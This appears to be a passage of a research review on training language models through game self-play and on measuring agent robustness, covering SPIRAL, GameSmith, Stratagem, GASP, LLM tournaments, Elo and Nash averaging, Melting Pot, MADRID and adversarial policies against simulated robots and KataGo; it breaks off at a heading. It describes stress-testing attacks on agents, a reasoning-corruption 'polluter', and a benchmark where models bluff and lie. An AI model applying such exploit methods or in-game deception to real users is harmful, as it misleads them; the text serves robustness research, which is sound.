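SPIRAL used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which has a three-card deck), and a negotiation game in which players trade resources they value differently. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Self-play on the three games raised its average on eight mathematics, science and knowledge tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%. Some other models benefited less from self-play, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gained 2.0 points.

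Training Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker alone produced most of the improvement, bringing the model to 43.4%. Adding the other two games raised the score by about one percentage point.

Liu and colleagues also trained the model against fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model improved and then levelled off. Its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, whereas the self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-play kept providing a suitable challenge, while the model trained against Gemini learned only to exploit Gemini. The reasoning scores fit that explanation, but the win rates support it only weakly, because a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against a recent copy.

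### Good reasoning and resistance to exploitation

A model can do well on mathematics tests and still be easy to exploit. In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and can bet one more. Suppose a model bets only when it holds the king, the highest card. An opponent who notices can fold a queen whenever the model bets, losing one chip instead of two. The model might have this habit even if it calculates the odds of each hand correctly, so a mathematics test would not reveal it.

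SPIRAL's game results are more relevant to robustness. The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last column gives the average win rate across three games not used in training: Snake, Pig Dice, and Truth and Deception.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% | 19.2% |
| Specialist trained on that game | 56.6% | 48.5% | 39.1% | 68.5–69.4% |
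| Trained on all three | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% | 71.8% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% | 66.1% |

The model trained on all three games did better than the specialist at poker but worse than the specialists at tic-tac-toe and negotiation. On unseen games, it scored only two or three points higher than the specialists. The instruction-tuned model without SPIRAL training was the best negotiator. Training on more games therefore did not consistently make the model stronger at each one, even against an opponent that was not trying to exploit it.

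A model could also do well against Gemini and still have serious weaknesses. At Pig Dice, the negotiation specialist won 98.6% of its games against Gemini but only 1.1% against the other two specialists.

### Writing and checking new games

Three games are too few to show much about variety. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write more. GPT-5 designs a game, then writes its code inside one of three templates based on SPIRAL's games: placing marks on a grid, betting on hidden cards, or trading resources. The template's fixed code assigns rewards and controls what each player sees. GPT-5 supplies the parts that vary, such as the legal moves or the win condition. In one resulting game, a player captures a stone by trapping it between two others. In another, the hand with the highest middle card wins.

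Code that runs without errors may still implement the wrong game, so GameSmith checks each one in several ways:

1. **Replays.** The system plays the same moves in two versions of the game. If only the symbols differ, the results must match. If the opponent's hidden cards differ, the player must see exactly the same information until the cards are revealed.
2. **Trial play.** Simple bots that try to maximise their own scores must produce a winner in at least a quarter of games.
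3. **A second implementation.** Another model, Qwen3-32B, writes the game from the same description without seeing GPT-5's code. The system rejects the game if the two versions ever disagree about the result.
4. **A duplicate check.** The system rejects a game if it always gives the same results as one already in the collection.

To test the checks, Li, Zhang and colleagues put 30 faults into the three original games, and the checks caught them all. Only the second implementation caught the faults that swapped winner and loser. The team also compared ten accepted games by hand with their descriptions. Eight matched exactly, and two had small differences. One of those two games rounded its scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

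GPT-5 proposed 80 games, of which 26 entered the collection. These 26 and SPIRAL's three games form 29 families, each consisting of a game and its variants. The 336 variants change the symbols, the rules or the size of the game.

### Does the number of games matter?

GameSmith first trains a model to imitate Qwen3-32B playing against itself, then trains it through self-play. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested GameSmith on 13 benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

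To isolate the effect of variety, they fixed the number of training examples and changed how many game families the examples came from. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1% with 4 families and 63.5% with 23, with the largest gain between 4 and 8. When they used all 29 families and varied the number of examples, the score hardly rose beyond about 1,000 examples. These results are good evidence that a wider range of games helps reasoning, but the experiment covered only the imitation stage, so it does not show how the number of games affects self-play.

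A second comparison used equal amounts of training text from SPIRAL's games, the GameSmith collection, and ordinary reasoning problems. The table shows average scores on the 13 benchmarks, with GameSmith's self-play stage in the last column.

| Model | Before training | SPIRAL games, imitation | Non-game problems, imitation | GameSmith games, imitation | GameSmith, after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
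| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 42.7 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of Qwen3-4B-Base's improvement came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning. SPIRAL's three games alone added 15.1 points, and the larger collection added another 1.9. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the reasoning from the examples and kept only the moves, the score fell to 28.8.

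Compared with training on SPIRAL's games, training on the larger collection helped this model mostly in mathematics, where it scored 6.1 points higher. In logic, it scored 2.1 points lower. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that many of the new card and trading games require arithmetic, which SPIRAL's games do not. The content of the added games may therefore have mattered as well as their number.

Mistral-Nemo-Instruct was the exception. Ordinary reasoning problems raised its score by 5.8 points more than GameSmith's games did, and SPIRAL's games slightly lowered it. The reasoning problems had the advantage that their answers could be checked, and the training set kept only correct solutions.

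### A baseline for hundreds of variants

A model that plays hundreds of variants visits each one only a few times, so SPIRAL's running averages quickly become out of date. GameSmith replaces them with a baseline that also uses results from other games:

b = (n × average result + κ × prediction) / (n + κ)

The average covers the n other plays of the same game, from the same seat, in the current batch. The prediction comes from a simple model of how rules, size and seat have affected earlier results, and κ sets its weight. In the main experiments n and κ were 4, so if the other four plays averaged 0.5 and the prediction was 0.1, the baseline would be 0.3 and a win would count for 0.7. GameSmith also subtracts an estimate of how favourable the position was at each move.

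Self-play with this baseline raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 62.5 to 64.9. With SPIRAL's baseline on the same games, the model reached only 62.7, so the extra variety did little for self-play without the new baseline. Across the four models, the new method's gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 points. The smallest gains are uncertain, partly because the self-play scores come from selected checkpoints, while the imitation scores come from the end of training.

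Models trained on the larger collection also drew fewer games. With SPIRAL's three games, the share of draws across the four models rose from roughly 10% early in training to between 25% and 31% by the end. With GameSmith's games and baseline, it ended between 5% and 14%. Draws suggest that models may be running out of useful things to learn from a small set of games, as the argument for open-ended learning predicts.

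### Playing unfamiliar variants

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the models played. The SPIRAL-trained and GameSmith-trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base each played best-of-three series against Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 54 variants that neither version had seen.

| Trained on | Series won after imitation | Series won after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL's three games | 26.7% | 33.5% |
| GameSmith's games | 39.7% | 42.5% |

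In direct matches after self-play, the GameSmith model won 62.7% of series on these variants. Most of its lead existed before self-play, which narrowed the gap against Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 13 points to 9. Part of its advantage was also basic competence, since the SPIRAL model lost a quarter of its grid games by choosing an occupied square or writing for too long.

The variants were new, but they came from 18 game families in the GameSmith collection, and the GameSmith model had trained on other versions of all 18. The test is therefore a better measure of how well the model handles changes to familiar games than of how well it handles new games. The model still lost most of its series against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had not trained to exploit it.

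### Habits that fail to transfer

Playing more games helps only if the model learns something that applies outside them. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRATAGEM* that rewarding wins alone does not ensure this. A poker player may win by following the rule "fold with the lowest card when the opponent bets", or by listing the possible cases and calculating the expected result of each. Both methods earn the same reward, but only the second is useful in a mathematics problem.

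Stratagem keeps SPIRAL's three games but changes the training signal:

new advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

GPT-4 assigns both scores based on the reasoning. φ runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the game to 1 for general reasoning. ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops coherently during the game. For example, if a win has a game advantage of 0.6, the advantage rises to 0.8 when both φ and ψ are 1. It falls to −0.2 when φ is 0 and ψ is −1, so training discourages the reasoning despite the win.

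Oddly, because the formula multiplies the penalty for a loss by φ, it applies the full penalty when the reasoning is general but removes most or all of it when the reasoning is game-specific.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, Stratagem beat Feng and colleagues' own run of SPIRAL on eight of nine benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Stratagem doubled the base model's score from 10% to 20%, but the test has only 30 questions, so the gain was three more correct answers. Training on all three games gave the best result on six benchmarks, though often by a small margin over the best single game.

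Stratagem also did better than SPIRAL on three unseen games. At Snake, for example, its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.35, compared with 0.15 for SPIRAL. With only ten matches per game, that difference could easily be due to chance.

General reasoning may not be enough against a hostile opponent. Training that discourages game-specific knowledge could improve a model's mathematics scores but also make it more likely to forget the exact replies that punish unusual openings.

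### Recovering from corrupted reasoning

Another approach trains a language model against deliberate sabotage. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, make one model play two roles, a polluter and an agent. The method, GASP, starts with a mathematics problem that the model reliably solves:

1. The model writes a correct solution, and the method cuts it off at the start or after a quarter, half or three quarters of the text.
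2. The polluter rewrites the next section, about a tenth of the solution, to include a plausible mistake.
3. The agent continues from the altered text. It earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the polluter earns the reverse.

At first the agent almost never recovers, so it has few successes to learn from. If it recovered 1% of the time and made eight attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one success would be about 8%. GASP therefore shows the model both the original and the corrupted section and asks it to write a correction. The agent then trains to produce that correction when it sees only the corrupted version.

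The researchers tested recovery on school mathematics problems that the model already solved reliably, with new corruptions written by GPT-5. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Training | Recovered the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 13.8% |
| Adversarial self-play alone | 40.5% |
| With corrections written by GPT-5 | 61.4% |
| With the model's own corrections | 98.2% |

The model's accuracy on uncorrupted problems also rose, from 77.2% to 82.9%. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues suggest that the model's own corrections worked better because they were closer to what it would normally write, so they required smaller changes to the network.

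This is stronger evidence of robustness than a higher mathematics score, because the test includes interference designed to make the model fail. But most of the improvement came from showing the model how to recover, and none came from playing a wider variety of games. GPT-5 was also a new polluter but not a fully adaptive one, because it had not trained against the finished agent. The experiment supports practising against a particular kind of attack, but does not show whether that practice would help against a rival in a game.

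### Leading models head to head

Several 2026 tournaments have pitted language models against one another. *Game Arena* (2026) tested ten models that were leading in February but have since been superseded. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was rated 1325 and Grok 4 was rated 773, which gives Gemini an expected score of about 96% against Grok under the usual Elo formula. In chess, the differences between models appeared mainly after the opening. All the models favoured the Sicilian Defence, a standard opening, so the early moves may have tested memory more than strategy.

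*GENSTRAT* (2026) makes memorised strategies less useful. It selects 50 games from a pool of 2,000, each as different as possible from those already chosen. The 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, are not told who their opponent is and remember nothing from earlier matches. The tournament's 40,412 matches therefore test play against unfamiliar opponents, without giving either model a chance to study the other.

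Strong general reasoning does not guarantee success in a non-transitive game. In *Not Yet* (2026), people outperformed language models at a version of Colonel Blotto in which each player divided up to 100 campaign trips among nine states.

Small specialised agents can also beat general models. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) used league self-play to train agents for a card game with hidden information. The top 20 agents won between 82.5% and 92.8% of their games against two open-source language models. An agent's rank among the other agents did not predict its rank against the language models (correlation −0.12). The lower-rated agent clearly won 26 of the 190 pairings among the top 20. *SocialGrid* (2026) also found lopsided match-ups between language models that overall rankings did not show, with smaller models sometimes beating larger ones.

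Some games also require deception. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had language models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to avoid discovery. The models coordinated elaborate bluffs and sometimes uncovered their opponents' bluffs, but Patel saw limits in their long-term strategy.

A win may come from a fault in the game's software rather than good play. *TextCraft* (2026) checked for this in a 900-game strategy tournament by having GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 audit the 270 games played by the top three models. The audit found no violations of the rules it examined and no reliance on unintended engine behaviour. Results can also go out of date as models change, so Lanctot (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, proposes continuous testing across ten games, with more matches for pairs of models whose relative ranking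 is still uncertain. This approach needed about 62% fewer games than a full schedule.

These tournaments compare existing models. In TextCraft, as in GENSTRAT, models keep no memory between games, so a player that loses to a strange strategy cannot adjust in the rematch, and a rival that finds one by chance cannot deliberately reuse it. An attacker outside the tournament could record every game and repeat whatever worked.

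## How can robustness be measured when opponents and games are unlimited?

A tournament measures play only against the opponents that enter it, and no tournament can include every opponent, map and set of rules. Researchers therefore estimate robustness from a sample of opponents, or search for situations in which the agent fails. Different methods can rank the same agents differently.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

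An average win rate requires only a set of opponents and enough games against each. Elo ratings can also compare players who have never met. If two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, the Elo system predicts that the first will win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games.

A single rating per player cannot represent a cycle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between paper and rock. They found a similar failure among the Go program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network, which judges positions, and the other its policy network, which suggests moves.

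| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

In two of the three match-ups, the player favoured by its Elo rating lost. The last column comes from an extension of Elo that gives each player two extra numbers to describe its place in a cycle.

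Win rates and Elo ratings also depend on how many similar players enter. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, so that each has an average score of 1/2. If a copy of C joins and the two Cs split their games evenly, the averages become 1/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/2 for each C, although nobody's play has changed. With nine copies of C, A's average would fall to 0.1 and B's would rise to 0.9. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that copies can distort the extended version of Elo too. The distortion can also affect training, because population-based training copies successful agents. If it picks them by Elo, each copy raises the rating of whatever beats it.

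### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to solve the problem of copies. In an imagined contest, two managers each choose a team by giving every agent a probability of playing. At a Nash equilibrium, neither team loses on average. If several teams qualify, Nash averaging uses the one with the most even probabilities. An agent's rating is its average result against that team.

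In the cycle above, the team gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each. When the copy joins, the two Cs split C's probability and get 1/6 each. A still meets the opponent it beats a third of the time and the opponents it loses to a third of the time, so its rating is 0 in both cases. The same goes for B and C.

This lets evaluators include every available opponent without checking for duplicates. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players, including one human, on 54 Atari video games. One manager chose players and the other chose the hardest games for them. The human tied for first place. They concluded that programs had appeared better than humans in earlier reports because the test suite had too many games that suited the programs.

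One drawback of Nash averaging is that ratings can jump after a tiny change in the data. Suppose A beats B in 82% of games, B beats C in 82%, and C beats A in 50.5%. All three then have a rating of 0. If A instead beats C in 50.5% of games, the team consists of A alone, and B's rating becomes its result against A, an 18% win rate. Telling the two cases apart would take roughly 10,000 games between A and C.

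The method also gives the evaluator too little control over how much each task counts. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that the method may base an agent's evaluation on just a few tasks even when there is a lot of data, and that evaluators cannot give important tasks more weight.

The original method works only for two-player zero-sum games. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extend copy-proof ratings to any number of players and to mixed motives. They imagine a mediator who draws a combination of strategies, one for each player. The combinations form an equilibrium if no player would gain on average by ignoring the mediator and always playing one fixed strategy. A strategy's rating is the average change in score from switching to it:

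rating(a′) = average of [score with a′ − score with the mediator's choice]

The other players keep following the mediator, so no rating can exceed zero. Many equilibria usually exist, and the method selects the one in which players lose the most by switching. Copying a strategy only duplicates an existing condition, so no rating changes.

Marris and colleagues simulated a development process by starting with eight random policies per player and repeatedly replacing the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. They then measured how far the population was from equilibrium in the full game. Selecting by average score and selecting by deviation rating both reduced this distance in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings reduced it in a game with mixed motives.

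However, neither copy-proof method measures exploitability. In a pool containing rock, paper, scissors and a player that chooses among them at random, Nash averaging rates all four at 0, although always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 and playing at random has an exploitability of 0. Marris and colleagues report a similar tie in a variant of the game and consider it correct, since no move in a cycle is better than another. That is reasonable for ranking strategies, but someone choosing an agent to face a hostile opponent would want to know which of the four is safe. And if the pool does not contain the strategy that beats an agent, no way of weighting the results will reveal that weakness.

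### Unfamiliar co-players

Testing an agent with held-out co-players at least prevents it from scoring well just because it knows its partners' habits. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced the best-known test of this kind, Melting Pot, with about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded it to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 games, most of them with mixed motives.

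Each scenario combines a game with a "background population" of bots. Developers can train their agents on the game as much as they like, but the agents never meet the bots before the test. Melting Pot's designers make the bots in three steps:

1. **Specify a behaviour.** In a game called Clean Up, players eat berries that grow only if somebody cleans the river. One bot cleans only when others are cleaning.
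2. **Train the bots.** They practise with partners that are likely to behave like the agents in the eventual test.
3. **Check the results.** Each candidate plays 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, and the designers reject it if it does not behave as intended.

Tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others, with bots as the remaining players. The 2021 version also filled some games with copies of a single agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

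These tests revealed weaknesses that did not show in training scores. In two coordination games, agents trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well in training as agents trained to maximise their own, but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only how to cooperate, so bots that did not cooperate could exploit them. In another game, a population worked well together but did badly when one member filled every role, because its members had specialised.

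Melting Pot rescales rewards so that different games are comparable:

score = (agent's reward − worst reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

The worst reward usually comes from a player that acts at random, and the best from an agent trained directly on the test scenario. Either can make the scores misleading. In the game Coins, random play did so badly that every other agent seemed good. For example, if random play earned −90, the tested agent 0 and the best agent 10, the tested agent would score 0.9. But Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate, which would have earned far more. In several other scenarios, the agent trained on the test did no better than random play, which inflated the remaining scores.

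Results also depend on which bots the designers choose. In Allelopathic Harvest, berries ripen faster when most plants are the same colour. Four visitors join 12 bots, and the visitors earn 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other colour. The designers picked bots that tend to plant green for one scenario and bots that tend to plant red for another. The visitors can earn more in the red scenario without being any better at dealing with strangers. A suite would therefore favour agents that stick to their own preference if it had more red scenarios, and agents that adapt if it had more green ones.

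A later contest applied the approach to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that some agents did well in particular scenarios, but few did well across very different ones. Agents often failed because they lost track of their goals or behaved selfishly. Such tests measure how well agents handle unfamiliar players, but those players have not studied the agents beforehand.

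### Training an attacker

Timbers and colleagues train an adversary against a victim whose policy is fixed, using a method similar to AlphaZero's that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In card games, the search uses the victim's policy to infer which hidden cards the victim probably holds, so the adversary needs access to that policy as well as the chance to play against it.

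They first tested the method in games where they knew the largest possible gain. The table shows how much of it the attacker found.

| Game | Victim | Share of possible gain found |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Plays at random | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained agent | 93% |
| Liar's dice | Trained agent | 97% |
| Simplified Texas hold 'em | Always folds | 100% |
| Simplified Texas hold 'em | Plays at random | 99% |
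| Simplified Texas hold 'em | Always calls | 69% |

The attacker missed almost a third of the winnings available from a player that always calls, one of the simplest strategies in poker. An older poker-specific method found 99% of them because it assumes the opponent will call. The accuracy of such estimates therefore depends on how well the attack suits the player it targets.

Even so, a trained attacker can reveal much more than ordinary matches. The trained Leduc agent was slightly more exploitable than random play, yet a nearly unexploitable player won only 30% of what it could have won against it, because an equilibrium strategy is designed to avoid losses, not to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

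Suppose each side would win 50% of games under perfect play. If an adversary wins 60% of its games against a victim, the victim's exploitability is at least 10 percentage points, apart from sampling error. It could be much higher, since a better adversary might win every game.

A failed attack shows much less. Timbers and colleagues attacked their own chess agent at several stages of its training and could exploit an early version but not the later ones. They suspect that the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had no successes to learn from. Yet the chess agent was far from perfect, since even with its full search it could not beat Stockfish above level 5. In five Melting Pot scenarios of a repeated rock-paper-scissors game, an attacker trained with one algorithm did no better than random play. Agapiou and colleagues then tried a different algorithm, which did very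 well.

The meaning of a successful attack can also depend on the rules. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary that beat their Go agent by getting it to pass at the wrong moment. The agent lost because most Go software counts hopelessly surrounded stones. Human players would have removed those stones before counting, and the agent would have won. The weakness is real under the software's rules, but it shows little about how the agent would do against a human.

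The attacks on the chess and Go agents used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day. Exact calculation is much faster where it is possible. In Leduc poker it took 30 microseconds, compared with 150 seconds for the trained attack.

### Blunders, costs and thinking time

Exploitability alone does not show how serious a weakness is in practice. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes three working definitions of robustness that address this problem in different ways.

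Human robustness means that an agent makes no game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. The definition assumes an observer who knows when the agent is about to go wrong and can hand those decisions to a player of ordinary skill. The agent fails if that player, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The word "consistently" rules out lucky guesses, and "deliberately" rules out a Go beginner who happens to block an attack while wasting moves capturing stones that are already lost. The definition also has to specify a set of opponents, because otherwise someone could make any program fail by inventing an unbeatable opponent that resigns whenever it detects a human.

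To test human robustness, people must examine the agent's losses, and the standard depends on whether those people are amateurs or professionals. Mistakes that they would also make don't count against the agent. A human-robust agent could therefore lose every game to an adversary that uses a strategy no person knows how to counter.

Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games while using no more compute per move than its victim. Suppose the victim took 1,000 days of processor time to train, and an adversary that took 90 days wins 60% of their games. At the 50% level, the victim's robustness is then at most 9% of the compute used to train it. The true figure could be lower, because nobody can try every possible attack. Since a second agent trained in the same way would win half the games, robustness at this level cannot exceed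 100%. The 90 days must include time spent training any earlier network the adversary started from.

An attacker who had the victim's weights could copy the victim and win half the games with no training. Tseng and colleagues therefore let their adversaries query the victim's network about any position but did not let them see its weights.

Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly an agent overcomes an attack as it uses more compute during play. Suppose 16 times as much search raises an agent's win rate from 50% to 95% against a copy with the original amount, but only from 10% to 20% against an adversary. The extra search makes the agent much stronger in ordinary play but does little to fix the weakness the adversary exploits. Tseng and colleagues base the overall score on the adversary against which the agent improves most slowly, so the score again depends on which adversaries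 they have found.

An agent can do well by one definition of robustness and badly by another. Some of the Go agents that Tseng and colleagues tested overcame certain attacks with more search, but those attacks took little compute to train and relied on blunders that an amateur would avoid. That might be enough for a developer who can allow long thinking times, but the weakness would remain in a system that has to respond instantly.

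### Searching for bad situations

An adversary usually has to steer the game from its normal starting position into one that the victim handles badly, but a tester who controls the simulator can start the game there. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used this approach, which they call MADRID, to test TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing system and was the strongest agent available for the full 11-a-side game.

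MADRID looks for starting positions in which some other policy does better than TiZero. It uses 51 such "reference" policies, comprising 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots. The search uses MAP-Elites, the method that keeps the best solution of each kind:

1. **Set up an archive.** MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts, with a separate set of cells for each reference policy. It begins with random positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players.
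2. **Change a position.** It picks a stored position and moves the players and the ball slightly.
3. **Estimate regret.** The reference policy plays TiZero from the new position, and TiZero also plays a copy of itself. A goal counts as 1, a conceded goal as −1 and no goal as 0. The estimate is the reference policy's result minus TiZero's result, averaged over four repetitions.
4. **Update the archive.** The new position goes into its cell if the cell is empty or the old position has lower regret.

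If the reference policy scores and TiZero's match against its copy has no goals, the estimated regret is 1 − 0 = 1. If TiZero instead concedes a goal in that match, the estimated regret is 1 − (−1) = 2.

TiZero outperformed all the reference policies on random positions. But in about 90% of the positions that MADRID kept, a nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero. From these positions, the reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time within 128 steps, in a game that normally lasts 3,000. Because the search selected positions for being difficult, these percentages don't measure how often TiZero fails in ordinary matches.

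The positions also showed what kinds of mistakes TiZero makes. It often passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of taking the ball, so a slow-moving attacker could walk past three of them and score. Developers could use a list of such mistakes to design further training, which they could not do with a single exploitability figure.

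A real opponent may be unable to create these positions, however, because it cannot choose where TiZero's players stand. Testing each weakness with an adversary that starts from the normal kick-off would show which ones matter in a match. The search also favours lucky results. Suppose a reference policy has a 20% chance of scoring from some position, while TiZero would play out a goalless match. The true regret is 0.2, but one time in 625 the reference policy scores in all four repetitions and MADRID records a regret of 1. A search through thousands of positions can collect many such errors, so a tester should replay the stored positions before relying on their scores.

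MADRID can also underestimate regret, because the best possible policy might do much better than any of the 51 reference policies. Samvelyan and colleagues found that later versions of TiZero exposed more serious weaknesses than earlier ones. A stronger set of reference policies might therefore expose more weaknesses.

### A moving yardstick

An agent's estimated regret can rise without any change in its play if researchers add stronger reference policies. The same problem affects any score that depends on the current population, including XLand's normalised percentiles. Suppose an agent earns 300 points in a game where the strongest known agent can guarantee 250, for a normalised score of 120%. A year later, a new agent earns 440, but the strongest known agent can now guarantee 400, so the new agent scores 110%. Readers comparing the two published scores would conclude that agents had become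 worse, even though the old agent would score 75% against the new standard.

A fixed scale avoids this. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses scores from a contest based on Melting Pot. These scores are scaled to the range of results from the Melting Pot 2.0 agents, so a score above 1 means an agent beat the best of those agents, and a score below 0 means it did worse than the worst. The scores stay comparable from year to year, but any faults in the original agents affect the scale, and the test becomes less informative once most entrants score above 1.

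Leibo and colleagues expected Melting Pot to improve over time as new learning methods produced better bots. Better bots keep the test demanding but make old and new results harder to compare. Between the 2021 and 2022 versions, the ranking of the three main learning algorithms changed, and the one that had been last came first. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was an added component that helps a network handle rewards of very different sizes. But the scenarios and the computing setup had also changed, and they list both as possible reasons another algorithm fell to last place.

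Testing old and new agents on both versions of a test would separate these effects. The win rates below are invented.

| | Old test opponents | New test opponents |
|---|---|---|
| **Old agent** | 60% | 45% |
| **New agent** | 75% | 60% |

If researchers tested each agent only against the opponents of its own time, both would score 60%, which would look like no progress. The full table shows that the new agent scores 15 points higher than the old one against either set of opponents, and that the new opponents are harder to beat.

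Trained adversaries make agents even harder to compare, because each agent faces a different opponent, trained to beat it. Giving every adversary the same training method and budget makes the results more comparable, although the method may work better against some agents than others. When a stronger attack appears, researchers need to retest older agents against it, because their earlier results only show that they withstood a weaker attack.

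## Can an agent stronger than any human still lose to a weak opponent?

Researchers have trained adversaries that beat a Go program no human can match on even terms, even though amateurs easily beat the adversaries. Earlier attacks on simulated robots show, in a simpler setting, how an agent can lose to an opponent that barely plays.

### Winning by falling over

In the simulated game You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid robot tries to run across a finish line and another tries to block it. Both had learned through self-play against randomly chosen older versions of each other, over at least 680 million timesteps. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million timesteps, without giving the blocker access to the runner's network. This training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

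The new blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up. The runner falls over even though the two never touch. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the runner's original opponent.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The table shows how often each blocker won.

| | Original blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner can see its opponent** | 47% | 86% |
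| **Runner cannot see its opponent** | 78% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against the original blocker, but the adversary could almost never beat it. The adversary must therefore have been winning by influencing what the runner observed. A blocker that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough, and training had found particular poses that made the runner play badly.

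The attack did not always work this well. In sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. It also did poorly when both players had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the four-legged body has fewer joints, so the adversary controls less of what its victim observes, although four legs may also make a robot harder to topple.

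Fine-tuning the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary forgot how to play its original opponent, but mixing in games against that opponent mostly prevented this. New adversaries then beat both fine-tuned runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original one. The new adversaries won by lying where the runner would trip over them, so fine-tuning had at least defended against the first adversary's method. Gleave and colleagues proposed extending the defence by continually adding new agents to a pool of opponents.

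These robots played below human level, and Tseng and colleagues point out that this might explain why they were so easy to beat. A much stronger agent might have learned to ignore an opponent lying on the floor.

### An adversary for KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns through self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches possible continuations before choosing a move. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked a version that had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

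The adversary was trained with a method similar to KataGo's, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent would choose the same moves it would. The adversary instead predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, though it had no access to the network's weights.

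An untrained network would lose every game against a superhuman program and have no wins to learn from, so training began against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a later version, and eventually to versions that searched more. The adversary could also learn from lost games, because its network had to predict details such as which player would own each point on the board at the end.

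The first successful strategy got KataGo to pass too early, so that the adversary could also pass and end the game while ahead. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. The strategy depended on how Go software counts surrounded stones, so Wang and colleagues blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. When they trained a new adversary against this patched version, it found a very different weakness.

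### Cyclic groups

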